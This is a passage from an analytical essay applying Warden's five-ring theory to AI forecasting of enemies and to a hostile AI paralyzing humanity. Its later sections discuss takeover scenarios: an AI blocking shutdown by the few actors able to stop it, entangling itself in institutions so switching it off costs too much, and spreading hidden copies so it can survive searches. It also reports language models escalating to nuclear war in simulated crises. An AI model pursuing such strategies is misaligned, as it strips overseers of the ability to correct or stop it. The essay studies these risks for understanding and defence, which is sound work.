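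How sure the attacker needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the attacker would lose nine times as much by landing troops against an enemy who is only hiding as it would gain by landing them against a paralyzed one, it should be more than 90 percent sure before landing them. The only estimate above that reaches that level comes from wrongly counting ten days of silence as ten separate pieces of evidence.

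Wrongly judging an enemy to be paralyzed would be most dangerous if that enemy had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In his chapter of Schneider and Grinter's book, Barry Schneider advises commanders not to mass their troops against such an enemy until its weapons are "silenced or neutralized". But weapons can be silent without being neutralized, and troops who mass because the weapons are silent may give the enemy the target it was waiting for.

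An attacker with a smaller aim can accept more doubt about whether the enemy is paralyzed. If aircraft only need to cross a border tonight, it does not matter whether the radar crews are dead, cut off or afraid to switch on their equipment, as long as they stay quiet until morning.

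## Whether superhuman modeling could make an enemy predictable

An attacker has to forecast what the next strike will do, even when unsure what the last one did. Planners using effects-based operations (EBO) tried to forecast whole campaigns and failed. A defender of Warden could reply that those planners weren't good enough, and that a planner far more intelligent than any human staff might foresee what they missed.

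Whether that is right depends on why they failed. They may have lacked data about the enemy. A difference too small for anyone to notice may have grown into a large one. The enemy may have worked out what they expected and done something else, or may have done something with no precedent. Better reasoning helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

### Facts the planner lacks

A better analyst can learn more from the same evidence. One able to compare every import record, electricity bill and photograph might have found many of the Iraqi nuclear facilities that American intelligence missed in 1991.

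But the available evidence may not settle a question. Suppose a bunker has an even chance of holding missiles, and the enemy sends the same trucks and guards to it either way. By Bayes' rule, seeing them leaves the chance at 50 percent, no matter who does the analysis. The attacker needs a new observation, such as a report from an informant, and a more intelligent analyst can only suggest where to look.

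Some facts are missing because they don't exist yet. If a minister hasn't decided whether to support a ceasefire, no intercepted message contains the answer.

### Errors that double

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches a certain size. Measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely makes the first error 1,000 times smaller. It then takes about ten doublings to grow back, because 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024. Ten doublings take 20 days, so the forecast lasts about 20 days longer. In general:

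extra days = doubling time × log₂(improvement in precision)

Measuring a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by about 40 days, and a billion times more precisely by about 60. A superhuman planner who understood the system perfectly would gain the same number of days from the same improvements in precision.

Weather is the best real example because meteorologists know the physics and can check their forecasts every day. According to *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, skillful forecasts outside the tropics and polar regions now reach about ten days. Cutting the starting error to a tenth would extend them to about 15 days, which corresponds to a doubling time of a day and a half in the formula above. Each further improvement in measurement adds less time than the one before because errors grow faster at small scales, according to a presentation at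 ECMWF, the European weather forecasting center.

AI has reopened the question of how far ahead the weather can be predicted. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 to bring the forecasts closer to the weather that followed. The error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average. In a smaller set, which they adjusted with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But they had to know the later weather to find the adjustments, and nobody has shown how to find them in real time. The same starting conditions reduced another model's error by at most 21 percent, so much of the improvement seems to have come from canceling GraphCast's own mistakes.

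A historian can likewise adjust an account of an enemy after a war until it explains everything that happened, so a good fit in hindsight is weak evidence that anyone could have forecast the events. The weather comparison is limited, too, because nobody has measured a doubling time for a political crisis and some effects of an attack are not very sensitive to small errors. If a planner overestimates an army's fuel by 1 percent, its trucks will still stop at about the expected time.

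### Opponents who use the prediction

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the predictor wins if the choices match. Suppose the opponent flips a fair coin, and the predictor chooses heads with some probability q. The predictor's chance of winning is

q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5

If an opponent chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, a predictor who can't see the coin will win no more than half the time on average, however often they guess heads. If the opponent chooses heads 60 percent of the time, a predictor who always guesses heads wins 60 percent of the time. Better modeling can therefore help a predictor exploit an opponent's habits, but the opponent can remove that advantage by letting a fair coin decide.

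In war the options are rarely equally good, so a commander who chooses at random must sometimes take a worse one. Suppose a convoy can deliver ten loads by a northern road or six by a southern one. The attacker can ambush only one road, and an ambushed convoy delivers nothing. A commander who always takes the better road delivers nothing once the attacker learns his habit. If he instead chooses at random, taking the northern road with probability 3/8, he delivers an average of 10 × 3/8 = 3.75 loads when the attacker waits in the south and 6 × 5/8 = 3.75 when the attacker waits in the north. No prediction can lower that average. But he would deliver ten loads every time without an attacker, so the attacker has cut his supplies by more than 60 percent without being able to predict his route.

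Randomness also protects only some decisions from prediction. A commander can choose tonight's route or hiding place at random, but a country can't relocate its refineries that way, and few leaders would decide at random whether to surrender.

An opponent can also defeat a predictor by establishing a pattern and then breaking it, without choosing moves at random. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model forecast the other's next move, and then both moved simultaneously. Payne scored the moves on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war).

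| Model making the forecast | Average error in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

The forecasts were fairly good on average but failed at some of the most important moments. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns as a deadline approached, often threatening more than it carried out. Gemini cited this pattern and forecast a conventional mobilization. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the game's rule for accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Gemini noted that false alarms like these might hide a real attack, but it still forecast only a threat. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline.

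A better forecaster might have realized that a player who will lose at the deadline has little reason to stay restrained. More intelligence could therefore correct Gemini's mistake, unlike a wrong guess about a fair coin toss. The games are also weak evidence about human enemies. Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

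### Reactions nobody has seen

Suppose historians find 20 wars similar to the one a planner expects, and a certain reaction happened in none of them. The reaction could still be fairly likely. If its true chance in each war were 14 percent, the chance of its never appearing in 20 wars would be 0.86 to the 20th power, or about 5 percent. A more intelligent analyst of those wars would still have a sample of only 20.

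A good theory can partly make up for a short record. An engineer can estimate when a new kind of bridge will fail because she knows how steel behaves. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of governments. But a superhuman planner could probably think of more enemy reactions than a human staff could, and better judge which ones the enemy could carry out.

Planners do not always lack imagination, however. American military leaders had foreseen the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, so a better model would have helped only if it had persuaded the politicians.

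### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting contests provide the most direct evidence of how well AI predicts human affairs. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081.

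In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on this test. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites.

The comparison has weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, but the institute acknowledges that its own comparison grows less reliable with time.

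Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found none that beat the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. That includes the superforecasters' median forecast, which was one of the two that came closest. This matters for war because an attacker planning a secret strike has no public market to consult about how the enemy will respond.

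The forecasting site Metaculus runs a better test, because its human experts are still competing. It gives the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI bots, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It then compares the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten best bots, which it picks by their results on other questions. Wilson (2026) gives the bot team's scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, where zero means the two teams tied.

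| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference was far too small to distinguish from luck, so Good Judgment's remark that Metaculus professionals have always led "by a large margin" was out of date. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the four best individual forecasters in the summer tournament were still human, but that in a separate Metaculus contest that August, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

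AI now roughly matches the best human forecasters, having closed most of the gap within about a year. Some claim it has already surpassed them. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such stories are hard to weigh because people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

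The forecasting contests show that AI is good at gathering and weighing available facts, but they provide much less evidence about how well it predicts opponents who react. In a typical Metaculus question, forecasters estimated how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and Tesla doesn't change its deliveries in response to forecasts. A planner, however, has to know what an enemy would do if the attacker bombed one target instead of another.

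*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) comes closer to the planner's problem because it tests whether language models can forecast the effects of interventions. The models predicted the results of economic experiments from plans that researchers had registered beforehand. The results came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. Across 3,068 effects from 39 papers, the models did substantially better than forecasts of no effect or of the average effect in other papers. Those forecasts are easy to beat, however, and the people in the experiments weren't trying to defeat a prediction.

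### Simulated people

Another way to predict an enemy would be to simulate its people. Early attempts to predict individual lives were discouraging. In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, 160 teams used thousands of facts about American families to predict outcomes such as teenagers' school grades. The best models were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables.

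Researchers have since turned to language models, which can apply general knowledge about people to each case. In 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Centaur is a language model that they trained further on more than ten million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They tested it on participants whose choices were not in the training data. Their results imply that Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for the same model without the extra training and 57 percent for psychologists' specialized models. Centaur also did better than the original model on some new kinds of task, including logical reasoning.

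That is real progress, but the participants had no reason to hide their intentions. In a separate test with economic games, Centaur predicted human responses with 64 percent accuracy but an artificial agent's responses with only 35 percent. An enemy that let software make some of its choices might therefore be harder for such a model to predict.

Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that it models behavior without proposing any mental mechanism. *Science* (2025) reports complaints that it can recall far more digits than a person and react faster than any human could. The lack of a known mechanism matters even to a planner who only wants accurate predictions. An attack can put people in a situation unlike any in the training data, and without a mechanism it is hard to tell whether the predictions will still hold.

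Other researchers build "digital twins", language models given detailed information about one real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies in which people and their twins answered the same questions. An accuracy of 1 means every answer matched. The correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people.

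| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| A model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| A model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| A model with more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the model a long file on each person helped it tell people apart a little better, but its predictions were barely more accurate than when it had only a short list of facts such as age, income and party. A thick intelligence file on an enemy leader may therefore add less than planners hope. The average answers from the twins, the model's simulations of these people, were also inaccurate. They were about as far from the human average as the results of a ten-person survey would be.

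Other twins have done better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study that built twins from long interviews. They scored 0.83 on a general social survey, where 1 means matching people as closely as they matched their own earlier answers, but only 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices that affect one another. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that inconsistent human answers also limit any model, so some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove.

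Simulations of whole populations can also be inaccurate. Aaron Smith of the Pew Research Center found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. A companion article, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, adds that errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults. These models had a great deal of information about Americans, and they would probably do worse in a country where people are afraid to tell a pollster what they think.

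Repeating a simulation doesn't solve this. Steffen Jahn and colleagues compared 21 simulated surveys about plant-based meat with three surveys of real people. According to *Consistently Wrong*, on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), the simulated results could come to match one another well without matching real people's answers equally well. A planner could likewise run a simulated war 1,000 times, see the enemy surrender every time, and learn only that the simulation is consistent.

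### Correcting instead of predicting

The best argument for superhuman modeling is consistent with most of these limits. A planner doesn't have to foresee everything if it can choose actions that work across many outcomes, see quickly what happened and correct its mistakes.

If a forecast starts with an error of 1 percent that doubles every two days, the error passes 1,000 percent after 20 days. A planner who measures the situation again every two days, just as precisely, never has an error above 2 percent. Frequent observation can therefore keep a campaign on course indefinitely, while making the first measurement 1,000 times more precise delays the same error by only 20 days.

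A planner can also look for actions that make prediction unnecessary. If the convoy's two roads meet at one bridge, an attacker who destroys the bridge doesn't need to know which road the commander will choose. A superhuman planner could extend Paul Davis's comparison of best and worst cases to thousands of plans and possible reactions, and keep forces in reserve for the reactions its chosen plan handles badly.

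Large groups can be predictable even when individuals are not. If 10,000 soldiers each have a 30 percent chance of deserting, and they decide independently, the number of deserters will be between 2,900 and 3,100 about 97 percent of the time. A planner can make this prediction without knowing which soldiers will desert. But a single rumor could persuade most of them to stay or desert together, which would make the number much harder to predict.

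Correction would also have helped the EBO bridge plan, which had five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, and therefore a 33 percent chance of succeeding overall. If the planner can see when a step has failed and retry it once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96 percent of the time. The whole plan then succeeds about 82 percent of the time, even though the planner's forecasts are no better.

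### When correction fails

That result assumes that the planner notices every failure and that the enemy learns nothing from the first attempt. The table relaxes each assumption.

| Conditions at each step | Chance that the step works | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Second attempt as good as the first | 96% | 82% |
| Planner misses half of the failures | 88% | 53% |
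| Enemy learns, so a second attempt works only 20% of the time | 84% | 42% |
| Both problems | 82% | 37% |

When both problems are present, correction raises the plan's chance of success by only about four percentage points. An enemy therefore has good reason to keep its condition secret and to change its methods after each attack. Attackers often can't tell a paralyzed enemy from one that is hiding, so it is not an extreme assumption that they miss half of the failures.

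Deliberate randomness also makes correction less useful. If the convoy commander chooses a road at random each night, knowing which one he took yesterday doesn't help the attacker predict tonight's. The attacker can learn how often the commander uses each road, but the commander picked those odds because they protect him even if the attacker knows them.

A rare event may leave no chance to correct a prediction. A planner who wrongly expects an enemy not to use a nuclear weapon may learn of the mistake only when the weapon explodes. An attacker also can't undo the killing of a leader if the successor turns out to be worse. A planner who relies on correction should therefore prefer reversible actions, such as shutting down a power station without destroying it.

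This is a problem for Warden because a parallel attack may be over before the attacker can learn from its results. A planner who expects to make mistakes would rather strike a few targets, watch what happens and adjust, but this gives the enemy time to adapt. A superhuman planner could reduce this tradeoff by observing and deciding within minutes, as long as the effects appeared that quickly. It could detect a radar shutting down at once, but might have to wait weeks for a government to change its mind.

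The lack of practice may be the hardest problem. GraphCast learned from 36 years of weather records and Centaur from millions of choices, while a planner may fight a particular enemy only once. It can practice in simulation, and computers have become superhuman at board games that way. But the rules of a board game are completely known, whereas a simulated war contains only the reactions that its designers or training data supplied.

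Superhuman modeling would help most against an enemy with fixed equipment and regular habits, when the attacker can see results quickly and try again. It would help much less in predicting whether a government will surrender, since that may depend on a few people who hide their intentions and decide only once.

### A test with forecasts made in advance

Tests on past events can't settle how far modeling could go. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus distrusts claims of AI parity based on questions that already have answers, because information about the outcome can leak into the forecast. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* likewise warns that its tests on earlier data do not show that digital twins would predict the effects of new interventions.

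A better test would use war games between experienced officers. Before each game, an AI system would register a probability for every response the defenders might make to each of several attacks. The organizers would choose an attack at random, so that the system could not succeed by recommending only attacks with obvious results. Human experts would also make forecasts, and a simple rule based on past games would provide a baseline for both to beat.

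Some defenders would not know about the forecasts. A second group would know that a machine was trying to predict them, and a third would know this and could also use dice. If the system did well against the first group but no better than the simple rule against the second, the main obstacle would be that opponents react. If it kept its advantage against people trying to surprise it, the case for superhuman modeling would be much stronger.

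The test would need many games. If a system chose correctly between two equally likely responses 60 percent of the time, 100 games would barely distinguish its skill from luck, while 400 would do so clearly. The organizers could also give a second planner fast, accurate reports after every move instead of forecasts. If that planner won just as often, correcting plans after each move would have worked as well as predicting the enemy's responses.

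The defenders would have to be free to do things the organizers did not expect. Van Riper lost that freedom in the Millennium Challenge 2002 war game after he sank the American fleet.

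## Whether a hostile AI could treat humanity as a five-ring system

A hostile AI would have to know what kind of enemy it faced, even if it could predict people better than any general. Warden wrote about states, armies, cartels and guerrilla groups, and no published work seems to apply his rings to humanity as a whole. The closest military work is Marine Corps University's *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a 2030 scenario in which American and Chinese AI systems destroy each other, leaving people unhurt but without advanced technology. Writers on AI takeover discuss infrastructure and coordination at length, but apparently not in Warden's terms. The analysis below is therefore an untested inference from his definitions.

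The attacker here is a hostile AI, although Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that AI could cause a catastrophe without hostility or consciousness. They distinguish three possible endpoints: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. Strategic paralysis is closest to the loss of influence, but it is weaker than all three because it can end.

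### Nobody can surrender for everyone

Humanity meets only part of Warden's definition of a strategic entity. It is more self-contained than any state, since it has no outside trading partners, and it has enormous means to pursue goals, but nobody sets those goals for humanity as a whole. It has four of Warden's five rings: energy and food, transport and communications, about eight billion people, and the armed forces of nearly 200 states, which mostly prepare to fight one another. It lacks the central ring, leadership, since even the United Nations can't command its members' armies or surrender on their behalf.

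Without a central leadership ring, humanity as a whole can't be forced to give in by inflicting harm, because no leader could make a concession that everyone else would honor. An attacker can't decapitate humanity either. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for an AI takeover, discusses Francisco Pizarro, who seized the Inca emperor and dismantled the empire's command structures. The Inca Empire had a central ring to seize, so the analogy fits a single state better than the world.

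The missing center also helps an attacker, because humanity is already close to strategic paralysis and an AI would only have to keep people from organizing in time. People can organize when they see a common threat. Governments cooperated to eradicate smallpox, for example, but the main campaign took more than a decade against a virus that could not plan.

### What could stand in for a world leadership

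The simplest substitute is to treat each state as its own five-ring system. Each has leaders who can concede, but one government's concession doesn't bind the others. The attacker would also have many more targets to strike. If 200 states had 300 vital targets each, the total would be 60,000, more than four times as many as American forces struck in Iran in 38 days. Even then, any states the attacker failed to paralyze could help the rest recover.

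How much they would help depends on whether governments trust one another. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which about 50 current and former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

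The players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They thought the United States couldn't do both. The link between the two governments therefore mattered more than whether either leader survived, which is closer to Boyd's theory than to Warden's. But everyone in the room played the American side, so the exercises can't show whether China would have cooperated.

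Another substitute is the small group of governments and companies able to shut an AI down. For this one task, they are the closest thing humanity has to a leadership ring, though they don't govern it. The ring is more fragile when more of them have to act. Suppose there are six, and the AI has an independent 50 percent chance of blocking each one. If any one of them can shut the AI down alone, the shutdown fails only when the AI blocks all six, so it succeeds about 98 percent of the time. If all six have to act, it succeeds only about 1.6 percent of the time (0.5⁶).

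An AI running on one company's computers resembles the first case, and an AI that has spread across many companies and countries resembles the second. The RAND players worried about the second. They doubted that the US government could carry out a wide shutdown and noted that it would need help from the companies that make and run the affected systems, some of them abroad.

Shared global systems could also serve as the missing center. Trade, payments, long-distance communications and chip production connect most countries, so a failure in one could affect many states at once. In Warden's terms, they would be common essentials and infrastructure. But people depend on them unevenly, and many communities could feed themselves for a while without them. Losing such a system would harm coordination between countries more than people's survival. That is a reason to keep the separate communications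 and backup systems that the RAND players asked for.

### How Warden's assumptions change

Warden's advice rests on six assumptions, and an AI attacker affects them differently.

| Warden's assumption | With a hostile AI attacking humanity |
|---|---|
| Every enemy has the same distinct parts | Weaker, because humanity has no common leadership and the AI may already be inside its institutions |
| The center normally matters most | Weaker, because links between governments may matter more than any leader |
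| A leader weighs costs and decides for everyone | Weaker, but an AI that needs no concession can do without it |
| Vital targets are few | Stronger while only a few organizations can shut the AI down, weaker for the world as a whole |
| Physical damage is enough | Stronger for preventing one particular action, weaker if the damage also disables the AI |
| The enemy can't react in time | Stronger at first, because software can act in many places at once, but survivors may have years to recover |

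Overall, the changes make it easier to disrupt people suddenly but harder to control what happens afterward. Better forecasting doesn't remove that difficulty, because AI predicts habits more reliably than the choices of people who know they have an opponent.

### An attacker that needs no surrender

Many attackers failed because their enemy would not concede, as when Iran lost its supreme leader and still refused American terms. Such a refusal wouldn't matter to an AI that only needed people not to interfere, because it would not need a successor willing to sign an agreement or a working government to carry one out.

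Such an AI would still have to make the paralysis last. A brief disruption might be enough if it only needed people to be inactive for one night while it finished something, but if it needed them never to interfere again, even a small yearly chance of recovery would add up. Suppose paralyzed people have a 5 percent chance each year of regaining the ability to act together. The chance that they are still paralyzed after 50 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, the AI would have to keep the yearly chance of recovery to about 0.2 percent.

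This could give a hostile AI a reason to choose destruction, the option Warden mostly set aside. His moral objection might not restrain an AI, but the difficulty and unintended consequences of destruction still could.

The AI might also leave people alone once they were no longer a threat. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues in reply that conflict requires only that the AI want resources people have. The paper accepts that its premise that the AI's goals are insatiable could be false. If the goals were modest, the AI might have little reason to keep people paralyzed, let alone destroy them.

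### An attacker already inside the institutions

Warden's diagram puts the attacker outside the rings, looking for a way past the army to the center, but an AI that people use to run their institutions would already be inside. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who warns that some AI agents could become harder to deactivate by entangling themselves in power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives. The paper also quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which users feel that losing an AI called Agent-5 would be as disabling as working without a laptop and being "abandoned by your best friend."

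Dependence of this kind can protect an AI even if the AI makes no threats. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI it uses is hostile, and that a hostile AI would cause a loss of 1,000. Switching it off avoids an expected loss of 100. If the shutdown itself would cause a loss of 50, the government should go ahead. If hospitals, banks and ministries now rely on the AI and a shutdown would cause a loss of 200, a government with the same suspicions would leave it running. This is Warden's imposed cost, but people created it themselves by coming to rely on the AI.

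People could also lose control without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes AI systems outcompeting people for land, energy and raw materials until the economy no longer maintains the supply chains people need to survive. Necessities might become expensive, then unavailable. Warden's theory barely applies to this scenario, because it assumes that an attacker needs speed to prevent repair. Here, people might not attempt a repair, since each step would look like an ordinary business decision.

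An AI inside the system also has weaknesses, because its operators can inspect its work, limit its access and replace it, which they can't do to a foreign air force. Its advantage as an insider depends on how well they use those powers.

### An attacker that needs the same essentials

A state that bombs another country's power stations still has its own, but a hostile AI may depend on the same power supply as the people it attacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the most capable systems run in large data centers that need a lot of power and cooling, on chips from very few suppliers. An older post from the research group AI Impacts concludes that killing everyone would be suicide for such an AI, because people run the grid and make the spare parts. It estimates that an AI chip lasts about five to seven years. If a stock of chips wore out evenly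 over six years and nobody replaced them, half would be gone after three.

Forecasts differ on how long this protection will last. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, describes a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without people, and thinks it is plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates that forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

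They disagree mostly about physical work. Lee points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still haven't. He also doubts that AI could easily replace the unwritten knowledge of chip workers. If all those workers disappeared, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on those tasks, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by experiment. She thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware. Lee's examples are good evidence that machines spread slowly when people build and finance them, but weaker evidence about a world in which AI does much of the engineering.

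An AI that needed people might not need them to be free. Cotra and Lee both think an AI could run a society through workers wearing cameras and earpieces well before robots could replace those workers. Cotra suggests a thousand people might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions and hopes they would refuse. In Warden's terms, the AI would disable the leadership ring and keep the population and the essentials working. An AI that depended on people would therefore have a stronger reason than most human attackers to follow Warden's preference for attacking the center, because damage to the other rings would also hurt the AI.

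In his essay in Schneider and Grinter's book, Warden argues that aircraft can often take the place of an occupying army, but not when the attacker wants to colonize or take over the enemy's homeland. An AI that wanted people's land and energy would fall under that exception, so it would need robots or obedient workers on the ground as well as a way to stop resistance.

According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, people are safe only while the AI's dependence on them, plus its losses in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources they need. Suppose people need 10 percent of all resources, and by taking that share the AI would lose 6 percent in human work and 7 percent in fighting. It would lose 13 percent to gain 10, so it does better by leaving them alone. If automation cuts the value of human work to 2 percent, the AI would lose only 9 percent and does better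 by taking their share. But if the economy also grew tenfold while people's needs stayed the same, they would need only 1 percent, and a 9 percent loss would be enough to protect them.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a population model. In the model, an AI population that depends entirely on people to maintain it is limited in its growth by their survival, but a sufficiently autonomous one can keep growing as the number of people falls. Both results are theoretical, so they show the effects of dependence under stated conditions but not how dependent future AI will be.

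### Takeover scenarios and their critics

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI wouldn't have to be much more intelligent than people to defeat them. Using an earlier estimate by Cotra, he calculates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. The copies could earn money and buy computing power to run more copies.

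Karnofsky responds to the problem of the missing center by arguing that the attackers would be better coordinated than the defenders. Many companies and governments might have their own AI, but he thinks this balance of power would fail if the AIs shared goals and worked together against people. He assumes this cooperation in order to ask whether an attack could succeed. Critics can fairly ask why AIs from rival companies would trust one another, since a group of AIs might also lack a leader who could set goals for all of them.

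Defenders might also have AI on their side. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* discusses Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that AIs that share people's aims could compete for power as effectively as a rogue one. But if people had to approve each action, their AIs might be too slow. If people handed the whole defense to an AI, it would fill the missing central ring, and they would have to trust it.

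*The Problem*, a 2025 article by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic. It calls extinction the default outcome if governments don't halt development, and the institute's research leaders put the chance above 90 percent without an aggressive policy response. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in a book the same year.

A RAND team tested whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, team leader Michael Vermeer says they began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe out. They concluded that even a war using every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team could not rule out extinction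 through disease or extreme changes to the climate. It found that an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, human help and concealment for long enough, and the ability to keep going without people.

One argument in the discussion under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the study, is that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. Dispersal would then protect people less, since isolated communities can outlast a disaster more easily than a permanent ruler. The argument doesn't explain how the AI gains control. Karnofsky addresses that earlier step, and he counts people as defeated if AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain them. He and Vermeer can both be right, because people might be very hard to exterminate but easier to keep from acting.

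The two sides also disagree about infrastructure. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic that people can design practical safeguards to protect critical systems from a superintelligent attacker. Such safeguards would also work against a human attacker using such an AI. The essay is less confident but argues that the attempt is worthwhile. In *AI 2027*'s worst ending, the safeguards would come too late, because people help the AI build the industry it needs before it turns on them.

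### The rings of a rogue AI

People trying to stop a rogue AI could likewise analyze it as a five-ring system. Warden claimed only that systems based on living things share the five parts, but his table includes an electric company, so applying the model to an AI is not a large extension.

| Ring | What it might contain | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The copies that make plans, and their communications | Any copy may be able to replace another |
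| Organic essentials | Electricity, chips, cooling and money | People need most of these too |
| Infrastructure | Data centers and networks | They also serve ordinary users |
| Population | Working copies, and people who help it | Some people may not know whom they are helping |
| Fielded forces | Robots, software and human allies that protect it | They may look like ordinary machines, programs and businesses |

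Karnofsky thinks a rogue AI would be vulnerable at first, because people could shut down the few places where most servers are. So in his scenario the AIs need a "headquarters", meaning property where they can run safely. Vox reports that current models already run across multiple data centers, so shutting down a rogue AI might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

Decapitation is a poor method against an AI that can copy itself. Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 hidden copies and people have a 99 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They would find 990 on average, but their chance of finding all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. The search will almost certainly fail if one surviving copy is enough to start again. But if the AI needs hundreds of copies working together to do serious harm, the same search would paralyze it, at least until the remaining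 copies find more computers.

Imposed cost may not work either, because an attacker must know what an enemy values in order to threaten it. The AI in the RAND exercises did not communicate, and the players said they would need to understand its motives and psychology before they could deal with it.

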